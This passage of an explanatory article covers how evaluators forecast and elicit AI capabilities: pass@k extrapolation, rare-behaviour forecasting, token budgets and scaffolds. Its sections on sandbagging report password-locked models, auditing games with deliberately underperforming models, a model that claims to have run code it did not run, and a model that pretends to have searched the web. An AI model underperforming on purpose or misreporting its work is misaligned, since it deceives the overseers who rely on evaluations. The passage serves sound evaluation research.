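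More attempts at the unsolved tasks can help. Kazdan and colleagues simulated 100 tasks, half with a success rate of 30% and half with a rate of zero. When they divided a small number of attempts equally among the tasks, their method couldn't determine whether the unsolved half was impossible or merely hard, and its forecasts were too high. They then gave each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by choosing the least-tried task. The forecasts quickly approached the correct answer of 50%.

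That example is easy because no task has a success rate between zero and 30%. When many tasks have low but non-zero success rates, the same simulations show little or no advantage from moving attempts between tasks, since most attempts already go to hard tasks.

It is also unclear how often a language model's success rate is exactly zero. Like the random program that Harding and Sharadin imagine, a language model usually has some chance of producing any short text. Exact zeros are more likely to come from the test conditions, such as a missing tool or a token limit too low for any correct answer. But a rate of one in a trillion is effectively zero for a forecast of 10,000 attempts, so the important quantity is the number of tasks whose rates are too low for a success to be likely in the planned number of attempts.

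### How accurate the forecasts have been

Kazdan and colleagues compared three ways of predicting pass@k, using records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and resistance to harmful requests. They applied each method to a small part of the records, typically between 1 and 100 attempts per problem, to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000. They then compared the predictions with the values calculated from the full records.

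The most common method, regression on the early pass@k results, did worst and often predicted success rates above 100%. It treats the results for different values of k as separate observations, although they all come from the same attempts. A method from Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts the observed success rates into bins and fits a beta distribution to them, did better but consistently predicted too few successes at high k. In their own simulations, it had estimated a power law's exponent with about a tenth of the error of regression.

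The best method fits the beta distribution directly to the number of successes and attempts on each task. Kazdan and colleagues combined it with their rule for sending attempts to the hardest tasks, and the combination gave the most accurate predictions across models and datasets. In a simulation with only 256 attempts split equally among 64 tasks, the direct fit had a typical error of less than half a percentage point at k = 1,000, against about 17 points for the binned version. However, the simulation suited the method because it drew success rates from a uniform distribution, which is a beta distribution.

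Kazdan and colleagues have records of 10,000 attempts per problem, so they can't measure success rates below about 1 in 10,000 or determine whether the hardest tasks are impossible. They also acknowledge that AI companies need forecasts for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude larger.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) tested how much five attempts per task can reveal in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. They used 104 sets of results, each from one model on one benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per task. They fitted a mixture of up to four beta distributions to five of the attempts per task and predicted the results for 60 attempts. For comparison, they treated each task's observed success rate as its true rate, so a task with no successes in five attempts counted as impossible.

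They measured the error on two quantities: the chance that all 60 attempts succeed and the average of pass@1 to pass@60. On 3,600 graduate-level science questions, the mixture reduced the mean error from 13.7 percentage points to 1.4. On one collection of 30-question mathematics tests, it reduced the error from 12.9 to 4.8. A single beta distribution was enough for every science dataset, so the improvement there didn't depend on using a mixture.

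The number of tasks limits precision. On a mathematics contest with 30 questions, the 95% intervals for the 60-attempt results were 25 to 30 points wide. Tironi and colleagues recommend calculating results directly when there are at least k attempts per task, and using the beta mixture only when there are fewer. Their test covers a twelvefold extrapolation, so it provides little evidence that the method would work for a thousandfold one.

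An evaluator can use the same fit to forecast reliability. In the earlier example with α = 0.3 and β = 2, the model has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts at a random task, but only a 1% chance of succeeding in all five.

### Wrong answers and unfinished ones

A pass@k figure also needs a token limit, because an attempt that runs out of tokens fails for a different reason from one that ends in a wrong answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) collected ten attempts by each of ten models at each of 2,787 competition mathematics questions, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Recording whether each attempt was right, wrong or unfinished, and when it ended, made it possible to estimate the chance of a right answer at any lower limit without running the models again.

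Pass@10 averaged 0.4% with a 128-token limit, 51% with 512 tokens and 96% with 4,096. More tries would do little for a question whose shortest correct answer doesn't fit within the limit. Weaker models mostly failed by giving wrong answers, while several stronger models more often failed by not finishing. An evaluator who sees mostly unfinished attempts should consider raising the token limit before running more attempts.

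Jiang and colleagues fitted their method to about half the questions and used it to predict pass@10 on the others. At 512 tokens, the observed pass@10 was 51%. Putting each question's predicted success rate straight into the single-task formula gave 90%. The estimate was 52% when they let the true rates vary around the predictions according to a beta distribution and corrected the predictions' average.

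When success rates vary between tasks, calculating pass@10 (the chance of at least one success in ten tries) from the average rate can greatly overstate it. If a model succeeds 40% of the time on one task and never on another, its average success rate is 20%. That would give a pass@10 of 89% if both tasks had that rate. But the model will almost certainly solve the first task within ten tries and will never solve the second, so its true pass@10 across the two is about 50%.

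### Rare behaviours in widely used models

Companies face a related problem when they release a model to millions of people. Many people send different requests, rather than one person repeating the same task, and a behaviour absent from a test of 1,000 requests may appear among a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, introduced a way to forecast such behaviours.

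The method first estimates each test request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one response to it shows the behaviour. Requests that look equally harmless after one response can have different probabilities. The forecast uses only the ten highest, converting each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). A result from extreme value statistics suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

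Suppose the highest elicitation probability we expect is 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) among 100 requests and 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) among 1,000. The exponent has halved in size, from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, the highest probability would be 1 in 100 among 10,000 requests and 1 in 10 among 100,000. A behaviour that was very unlikely to appear in the test would then be easy to produce with the right request.

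For the main tests, Jones and colleagues used a model to write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In their broader tests on the single most effective request, 72% of forecasts were that close.

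In those broader tests, the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that used all the probabilities instead of the top ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which matters because a safety test should err toward forecasts that are too high.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which the researchers could read directly from the model without sampling responses. That shortcut won't work for a long task with many correct solutions. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead sampled 100 to 500 responses to each request. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

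The method assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, though they note that attackers may adapt to the model and people may find new uses for it. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas forecasting from 1,000 test requests to a billion requires extrapolating by six.

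OpenAI has tested how well past conversations predict a new model's behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They compared how often the new model misbehaved in these replies with how often it misbehaved after release. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, on how often it used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web.

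Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real software. Changes in the conversations alone would have put the forecasts off by at most a factor of about 2.5. This supports the assumption for ordinary users of successive models, but not for determined attackers or for models with new tools. But overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were more useful for behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

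This kind of simulation measures rates directly, so it can miss very rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling the conversations most likely to cause trouble and then correcting for that choice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of a single rare event, which could provide better starting numbers for forecasts like Anthropic's.

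### When many tries matter

One success in 10,000 attempts is useful only if somebody can find it. A computer can check a formal proof, and a programmer can run tests on each version of a program. Someone trying to get a model to answer a forbidden question can often tell when it hasn't refused, but not always whether its answer is correct.

When people can't check a model's answers, they often pick the most common one. Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%. More attempts would find more correct answers without making them the most common. On problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, more attempts would only make that answer more certain to be picked.

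The checker's rate of accepting wrong answers must also be low compared with the model's success rate. If a model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts and the checker accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts will produce about ten false successes for each real one. That may still be useful if an expert can review eleven answers quickly, but it is much less useful if each answer takes a month to test in a laboratory.

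Attempts have to be cheap as well. At $300 each, 10,000 attempts at a single Erdős conjecture would cost $3 million, while 10,000 short replies may cost very little. An attacker whose failed attempts trigger an alarm may get only a few tries, so pass@5 could describe the danger better than pass@10,000. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the same software doesn't have that limit. Evaluators should base k on the number of attempts that the people they are worried about could realistically make and check.

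## How much more models do when evaluators try harder

When a low token limit or a broken tool makes success impossible, evaluators have to improve the model's setup rather than repeat the attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common ways to do this, such as prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line, agent software that plans and revises, and several copies of a model that criticise each other's work. It cites research in which such methods improved performance about as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

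The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what the same model can do when evaluators put in more or better effort. It can be large. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR's finding that, on some agent tasks, performance depended much more on how evaluators elicited a model's abilities than on which version of the model they tested.

### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

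In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at AISI published a study of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with far larger token budgets than usual. The main experiment tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. The five benchmarks in this experiment cover command-line work (TerminalBench), changes to real software projects (SWE-Bench Pro), expert mathematics (FrontierMath), expert questions from many subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical conversations (HealthBench). The study also includes earlier results from two cybersecurity tests: a set of 71 short hacking tasks and the simulated attack The Last Ones.

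All the models used the same simple agent software. When the record of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, and was told whether each was correct in one condition and only that it had been saved in the other.

The table shows the average gain between the top of the usual budget range and the largest budget in the study. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes each tenfold increase in tokens within that range adds the same amount.

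| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

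The fourth column shows little gain on TerminalBench only because that benchmark's usual token budget was already close to the study's limit. All six models were still improving on it at 10 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An elicitation gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states both token budgets.

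The gains also vary widely between models. The average gain on FrontierMath is 11.7 points, plus or minus 11. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the average gain amounts to between one and two problems.

The scoring was generous because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no way to identify the correct one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most benchmarks.

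### Solving more tasks, or solving them more often

On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from about 30% to 42%. A score from single runs depends on both the share of questions the models are able to do and the detection probability p, so it can't show which of them rose. The models might have been able to do 60% of the questions all along and become more reliable on them, with p rising from 50% to 70%. Or p might have stayed at 50% while the share they were able to do rose from 60% to 84%.

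In the first case, an evaluator with the smaller budget could have found nearly all the same questions by running each one five times, but in the second, no number of repeats would have found the extra 24% of questions.

McFadyen and colleagues use three measures to tell these cases apart. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of its five runs, which excludes lucky one-off successes. *Reliability* is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed. *Efficiency* is the number of output tokens a solution takes.

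Reach and reliability resemble ψ and p but don't estimate them. In the earlier occupancy example, the model could do about 45 of 100 tasks (ψ) and succeeded on 36% of its attempts at those (p). It solved 26 tasks at least twice, with 66 successes in 130 attempts, so its reach would be 26% and its reliability 51%. Reach is lower than ψ because it leaves out tasks the model can do but solved fewer than two times. Reliability is higher than p because it covers only the tasks where the model did well.

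Reach can also rise when the model has gained no new abilities. If the same model solved each of its 45 tasks 60% of the time, it would solve about 41 of them at least twice, and reach would rise by 15 points.

With that caution, the study found that newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. In FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the short hacking tasks, reach and reliability improved mostly on the harder tasks.

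But newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, according to AISI's summary. So a model's record on a task is weak evidence of whether its successor can do it, even when the successor's overall score is higher.

### Answering again or starting again

Part of the benefit came from letting models answer more than once. Between the first submission and the last, the share of runs with a correct answer rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9 without it.

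The 25-point gain is realistic only for users who can check answers, so an evaluator who assumes feedback will overestimate p for everyone else.

HealthBench results show that one kind of evaluator effort can improve a model's performance when another does not. The average score barely changed when the token budget rose from 16,000 to 10 million. But repeated submissions raised the success rate by 14 points when McFadyen and colleagues counted an answer as successful if it scored above the overall median. An evaluator who had tried only larger budgets would have concluded that the models could do no better.

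The same tokens can also pay for one long run or ten shorter ones. The next table gives the share of tasks with at least one success, averaged across models, when the total budget is the same:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

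Splitting a token budget into several short runs works well for questions that a model can answer quickly, but each run needs enough tokens to make progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs beat one long run once the total budget passed about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, that happened only between 23 and 30 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and the three newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the FrontierMath comparison (GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) did better with one long run.

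Several short runs sometimes get better results from new models than one long run. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how agents' solutions to open-ended tasks improved as the agents used more tokens. The solutions improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and long runs eventually did worse than sets of independent short runs with the same total number of tokens. An evaluator testing whether a model can do a task should therefore try both.

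### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

Cybersecurity tests give the clearest evidence that models can do some tasks only with a large token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a report on work with the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, and recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual budgets.

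For that 8% of tasks, the detection probability within 10 million tokens was zero or close to it. AISI made too few runs to tell which. For example, a model that solved a task once in five runs, after 30 million tokens, might have solved it within 10 million on a luckier run.

Larger budgets are affordable for tests of this kind. Runs at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. At that average, running each of 71 tasks five times would cost about $3,550.

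Irregular suggests choosing the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. A very small budget produces few successes, so each one is expensive, while a very large budget wastes money on runs in which the model has already gone wrong. The lowest-cost budget is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can be too small to show that a model can't do a task, because some tasks may need more.

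Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve the task, for 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so it is about 5 to 10 times as high for a task that takes a person ten times as long.

Suppose a one-hour task needs at least a million tokens and the power is 1, so the minimum grows in proportion to task length. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a model couldn't complete any task longer than two and a half hours, however many times the evaluator ran it. It would still get a full attempt at shorter tasks. Real tasks vary a lot around this trend, so the limit would cut off some short tasks, and some long ones would fit within it. AISI has checked the relationship only for software and cybersecurity.

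How hard evaluators try considerably affects forecasts, because many forecasts use a model's *time horizon*. The 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

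So the first model's chance of success on a typical four-hour task was 80% with the larger budget, and lower with the smaller one. But the twentyfold increase in budget extended the model's horizon only sixfold. If tokens had been its only limitation, the horizon would have grown at least twentyfold.

The 14-hour figure is less certain. According to AISI, the longest task in its suite of short hacking tasks takes about 12 hours, so the estimate comes from extending a curve beyond the data. Without the 2.5-million-token limit, some of the latest models solve too many of the tasks for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

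The token budget also changes how fast models seem to be improving. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. A forecaster who uses the smaller budget will underestimate both what current models can do and how quickly later ones will improve.

### The software around the model

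Agent software controls when the model plans, which tools it can use and what happens after an error. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three kinds of agent software while keeping the models and tasks the same. GAIA is a set of questions that test general-purpose assistants on skills such as browsing the web and reading files. Starace gave five models three attempts at each of 139 questions, 53 easier and 86 harder.

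The simplest software had the model alternate between reasoning and acting in a single loop. Another kind divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress. The last kind had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out.

The biggest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it answered 56% correctly with the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. If Opus could do 90% of the questions with either kind of software, its detection probability rose from 62% to 93%, and its chance of failing all three attempts at a question it could do fell from about 5% to well under 0.1%. Alternatively, the better software may have enabled Opus to do more of the questions. Starace reports average accuracy, which can't separate the two explanations, but three attempts per question would be enough for a rough occupancy fit with each kind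 of software.

No kind of software was best for every model. On the harder questions, the choice of software made a difference of 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their software. Among Anthropic's models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for the smallest model, 13 for the middle one and 3 for Opus, but not on the harder ones, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

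Some of the 28-point gap may come from the tools, because the simple loop used a web browser while the other two kinds used a search tool and a text editor. The gaps might also be different with extended reasoning, which Starace turned off for every model.

A technical fault could have hidden half of the effect for Opus. Some attempts ended early because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the connecting software couldn't read. This happened mainly to Opus and the mid-sized Claude Sonnet with the two more structured kinds of software. On the harder questions, about a fifth of Opus's attempts with those two kinds never finished. When Starace counted these unfinished attempts as failures, the gap for Opus was 14 points instead of 28.

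Leaving them out is reasonable, but it could make the gap too large if the fault mostly affected difficult questions. Here the logs recorded the errors, but a fault that made the model give an ordinary wrong answer would be much harder to find.

### Failures that repetition does not reveal

A model might also consistently perform below its ability, either because of its training or because it is deliberately hiding what it can do, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To test whether evaluators can recover a hidden ability, researchers have built models whose true ability they already know.

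In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used models that performed like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the full performance without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on a multiple-choice test took a few hundred examples.

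The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training on a weaker model's answers, many of which were wrong, often left performance well below the hidden level, no matter how many examples were used. This is a problem for tasks where the model may be better than any available human expert.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers, doesn't need demonstrations, but the model must sometimes answer correctly from the start. The method often recovered most of the ability, but it did poorly in mathematics when the model's visible performance was so weak that it rarely found a correct answer.

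*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several techniques on models of the same general kind. It reports that training worked best, showing the model examples in the prompt worked moderately well, and directly changing the model's internal activity did not work.

These experiments tested whether a known hidden ability could be recovered. An outside evaluator has the harder job of deciding whether a model has a hidden ability at all. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* using two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and the other team had to identify the underperforming models.

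After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the investigators had classified only one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right.

Prompting misled them most because many prompts improved the honest models as much as they improved the underperforming ones. Some of these prompts, such as Bible verses, had nothing to do with the task. Cedar, one of the two underperforming models, improved less than some of the honest models.

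Training on a single correct demonstration worked much better. It raised Cedar's performance on the tests to at least the level of its hidden ability. An analysis after the game found that it would have done the same for Oak, the other underperforming model, but the investigators ran out of time to try it.

But the training also improved some honest models, by about 10 points on two of the tests. Most models rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. Oak improved by about 35 points on a hacking test, although its hidden ability was only 13 points above its visible performance. So a large gain after training doesn't show that a model was hiding ability, or how much it was hiding.

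The investigators' method may also have inflated the gains slightly. They trained on the demonstration many times, measured performance along the way and kept the best result, which would sometimes have been high by luck.

Taylor and colleagues warn that, in real cases, a model that underperforms for reasons of its own might resist training in ways these models did not. They studied only ten models, including those from a practice game, and both underperforming models in the main game came from the same original model. Still, they recommend that developers train models on the task itself to remove possible sandbagging, since this worked even when the investigators couldn't tell which models needed it.

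A hundred failed attempts with different prompts may therefore share a cause. The attempts measure how often the model succeeds while it is underperforming. Adding even one demonstration changes the model's effort and can raise its success rate, p, from almost zero to a high value.

### Drawing out an ability or teaching it

When evaluators train a model as part of testing it, they need to know whether the training revealed an ability the model already had or created a new one. Either can raise the score by the same amount. The difference matters for safety because almost anyone who can train the model could unlock an ability that takes one example, but not one that takes thousands of expert examples.

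Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information a model takes from its training data. Their measure uses the number of bits it takes to encode a correct answer, which is −log₂ q if the model gives that answer probability q. A correct answer takes 2 bits if the model gives it a 25% probability, and about 0.1 bits if the model gives it 93%.

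During the first pass through n training examples, the researcher records the cost of each answer just before the model trains on it. After training, she measures the average cost per answer on new questions. Then

Excess description length = total cost during the first pass − n × average cost after training

Suppose there are 100 four-choice questions. Before training, a model can only guess, so encoding each correct answer using its predictions takes 2 bits. After training, this takes an average of 0.1 bits per answer on new questions.

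If the model already had the ability, the first example might be enough to show it what to do. The first answer then takes 2 bits to encode and the other 99 take 0.1 each, for a total of 11.9. Subtracting the 10 bits that 100 answers would take at the final rate of 0.1 leaves an excess of 1.9 bits. If the model has to learn the subject gradually, and the bits per answer fall steadily from 2 to 0.1 over the 100 examples, the total is 105 bits and the excess is 95. Both models reach the same final performance, but the second took in 50 times as much information.

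One example can have such a large effect because it may show the model which of its existing skills to use. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single demonstration shows it which kind of answer to give, without teaching it any arithmetic.

Teaching a model something new often means supplying many pieces of knowledge that are useful only together. If a task depends on 20 separate ideas and each example covers one at random, the model needs about 72 examples on average to see them all. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect the excess per example to rise at first when a model is learning something new, and to fall from the start when training only draws out an ability it already has.

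Experiments support the distinction. *Bits That Count* (2026) found that, across several model families and kinds of task, eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level. Donoway and colleagues also report that teaching a model a relevant skill first, such as multiplication, made later training look like elicitation and cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100.

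*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical language model, could produce up to half of the improvement from full training. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters was enough for 95% of that improvement.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to unwanted behaviour instead of ability. An openly available model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes reports running code that it hasn't run, although the researchers' ordinary test prompts didn't show this. They trained the model on examples of the behaviour while letting only 5% of its adjustable parameters change. This produced 64% as much false reporting as changing all of them. The same limited training had no effect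 when the examples showed angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs, which earlier searches had never found in the model.

The method works only by comparison, because a model learns nothing if you change too few of its parameters and everything if you change too many. Kane and colleagues didn't test it against other methods in a realistic audit, and it may not work as well for abilities.

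Excess description length depends on how the researcher trains the model, and so far it covers only training on worked examples. It also requires tasks with known answers, so it can't be used on an open conjecture. A small value doesn't prove that the model already had the ability. The noughts and crosses demonstration contained very little information, but it gave the model a complete list of winning moves.

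An evaluator can report the success rate at three levels of effort (without training, with one demonstration, and with a larger set of demonstrations) without having to settle every borderline case. Readers can then decide which level a given attacker or customer could manage.

### What a shared cause of failure does to the estimate

A token limit can distort an occupancy model's estimate in the same way as the shared prompt in the earlier example. The evaluator who made five attempts at each of 100 tasks estimated that 45 were within the AI model's ability. Suppose she had limited each attempt to 10 million tokens, and the AI model could do another 30 of the tasks with 20 million.

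Her results would be the same, so the fit would still give 45 and match them just as well. That estimate is right for a limit of 10 million tokens, but the correct figure for a limit of 20 million is 75.

More attempts at the same limit would only make her more confident. After 50 attempts at each task, the model would almost certainly have solved all 45 that it can do within the limit. The fit would then give a less than one in a billion chance that it could do any of the other 55. That calculation assumes those tasks have the same detection probability as the 45, but for the 30 long ones the true probability is zero.

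Deliberate underperformance can be even harder to notice than a token limit, because a model that imitates a weaker one still solves some tasks. The evaluator would then get a believable estimate of the weaker model's abilities.

Methods that save money on testing should be used carefully for the same reason. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable. A fault shared across tests makes a model fail consistently, so stable results alone don't justify ending the search for faults.

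To look for such a fault without repeating every failed task, the evaluator can rerun a random sample of them with a larger token budget, different software or a demonstration. AISI is working on a similar check that would keep raising the budget until the model's performance stops improving. HealthBench showed that a model that gains nothing from extra tokens may still gain from another chance to answer, so the evaluator should vary more than the budget.

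## Predicting success on tasks with no attempts at all

Rerunning failed tasks with more effort gives an evaluator no direct evidence about tasks she has never run. For an untried task, the updating formula for repeated failures only returns its starting estimate, ψ, so she needs other evidence to choose ψ. She can use features of the task, the model's results on similar tasks, and other models' results on the same task. Predictions are much better when somebody has already run other models on the task.

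### Letting the share able depend on the task

The basic occupancy model gives every task on a list the same ψ. Ecologists often let ψ depend on features of a site, such as the depth of a pond, and evaluators can do the same with features of a task. Since ψ has to stay between 0 and 1, the usual choice is logistic regression, which applies a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

log[ψ / (1 − ψ)] = a + b × feature

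The evaluator replaces the single ψ in the likelihood with this and finds the values of a, b and p that make all her results most probable. She can then calculate ψ for any task whose feature she knows, including one nobody has attempted.

Suppose the feature is the base-10 logarithm of the hours a skilled person would need, and the fit gives a = 1 and b = −1.5. The attempted tasks are mostly short and the untried ones mostly long:

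| Time a person needs | ψ | Attempted tasks | Of these, model able | Untried tasks | Of these, model able |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 73% | 50 | 37 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 hours | 38% | 30 | 11 | 30 | 11 |
| 100 hours | 12% | 20 | 2 | 50 | 6 |
| All | | 100 | 50 | 100 | 32 |

The model can do about half of the attempted tasks. If the evaluator assumed the same share for the untried tasks, her estimate would be 18 percentage points too high.

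The evaluator still needs repeated attempts on at least some tasks. Abubakari and colleagues show that occupancy models and the species distribution models that ecologists fit to single visits are special cases of one larger model. As before, she can estimate only ψ multiplied by p from single attempts, so if the AI model fails most long tasks, she can't tell whether it can't do them or is just less reliable on them. With several attempts, she can let both ψ and p depend on task length.

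Every feature must also be available for the untried tasks, which rules out anything measured during an attempt, such as the number of tokens used. The range of the features matters too, because if none of the attempted tasks had taken a person longer than ten hours, the 12% estimate for hundred-hour tasks would depend entirely on the assumption that the straight line continues.

### Ability minus difficulty

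Psychologists who design exams have a different method, which uses the results of many test-takers at once. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty. For AI models and tasks, it becomes

Chance of success = 1 / [1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)]

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e (about 2.7). Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the odds, so researchers have to fix the zero point, for instance by setting the average ability to zero.

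The evaluator estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which models solved which tasks, and the table can have gaps. If a model has an ability of 1.0 and has never attempted a task whose difficulty is estimated at 2.0 from other models' results, the formula gives it a 27% chance of success.

When nobody has attempted the task, its difficulty has to be predicted, and the prediction could easily be wrong by a unit in either direction. If the predicted difficulty is 2.0, the true difficulty could be 1.0, which would give a 50% chance of success, or 3.0, which would give 12%. If difficulties of 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, the average chance is 30%.

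The 27% is the chance that one attempt succeeds, whereas ψ is the probability that the model counts as able. To convert the 27% into ψ, the evaluator needs her threshold for ability. Suppose the errors in predicted difficulty follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a model must succeed on at least 10% of tries to count as able, the difficulty has to be below about 3.2, so ψ is 88%. If it must succeed on at least half, the difficulty has to be below 1.0, so ψ is 16%.

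### Predicting difficulty from the task's text

The Rasch model on its own can't estimate the difficulty of a task that has no results. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second statistical model that predicts a question's difficulty from its content. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to agents that write software.

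They first fitted the Rasch model to published results. They then described each task with an embedding (the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text) and with 15 ratings from a language model, on matters such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs and how easy the result is to verify. They fitted a linear regression to predict difficulty from these descriptions. To predict an agent's success on a new task, they put the task's predicted difficulty and the agent's known ability into the Rasch formula.

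To test this, they hid a fifth of each benchmark's tasks at a time and predicted which agents would solve them. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. The baseline ignored the task and gave each agent its average success rate on the other tasks. The last column is a ceiling because it uses task difficulties estimated from results on the hidden tasks.

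| Benchmark | Baseline | Predicted difficulty | Difficulty from actual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The predictions covered between 30% and 54% of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling. They also relied on each task's reference solution and, for the ratings, its tests. This material is often unavailable. An open conjecture, for example, has no reference solution. In a separate comparison on SWE-bench Verified, the ratings scored 0.845 with all this material and 0.786 with the problem statement alone.

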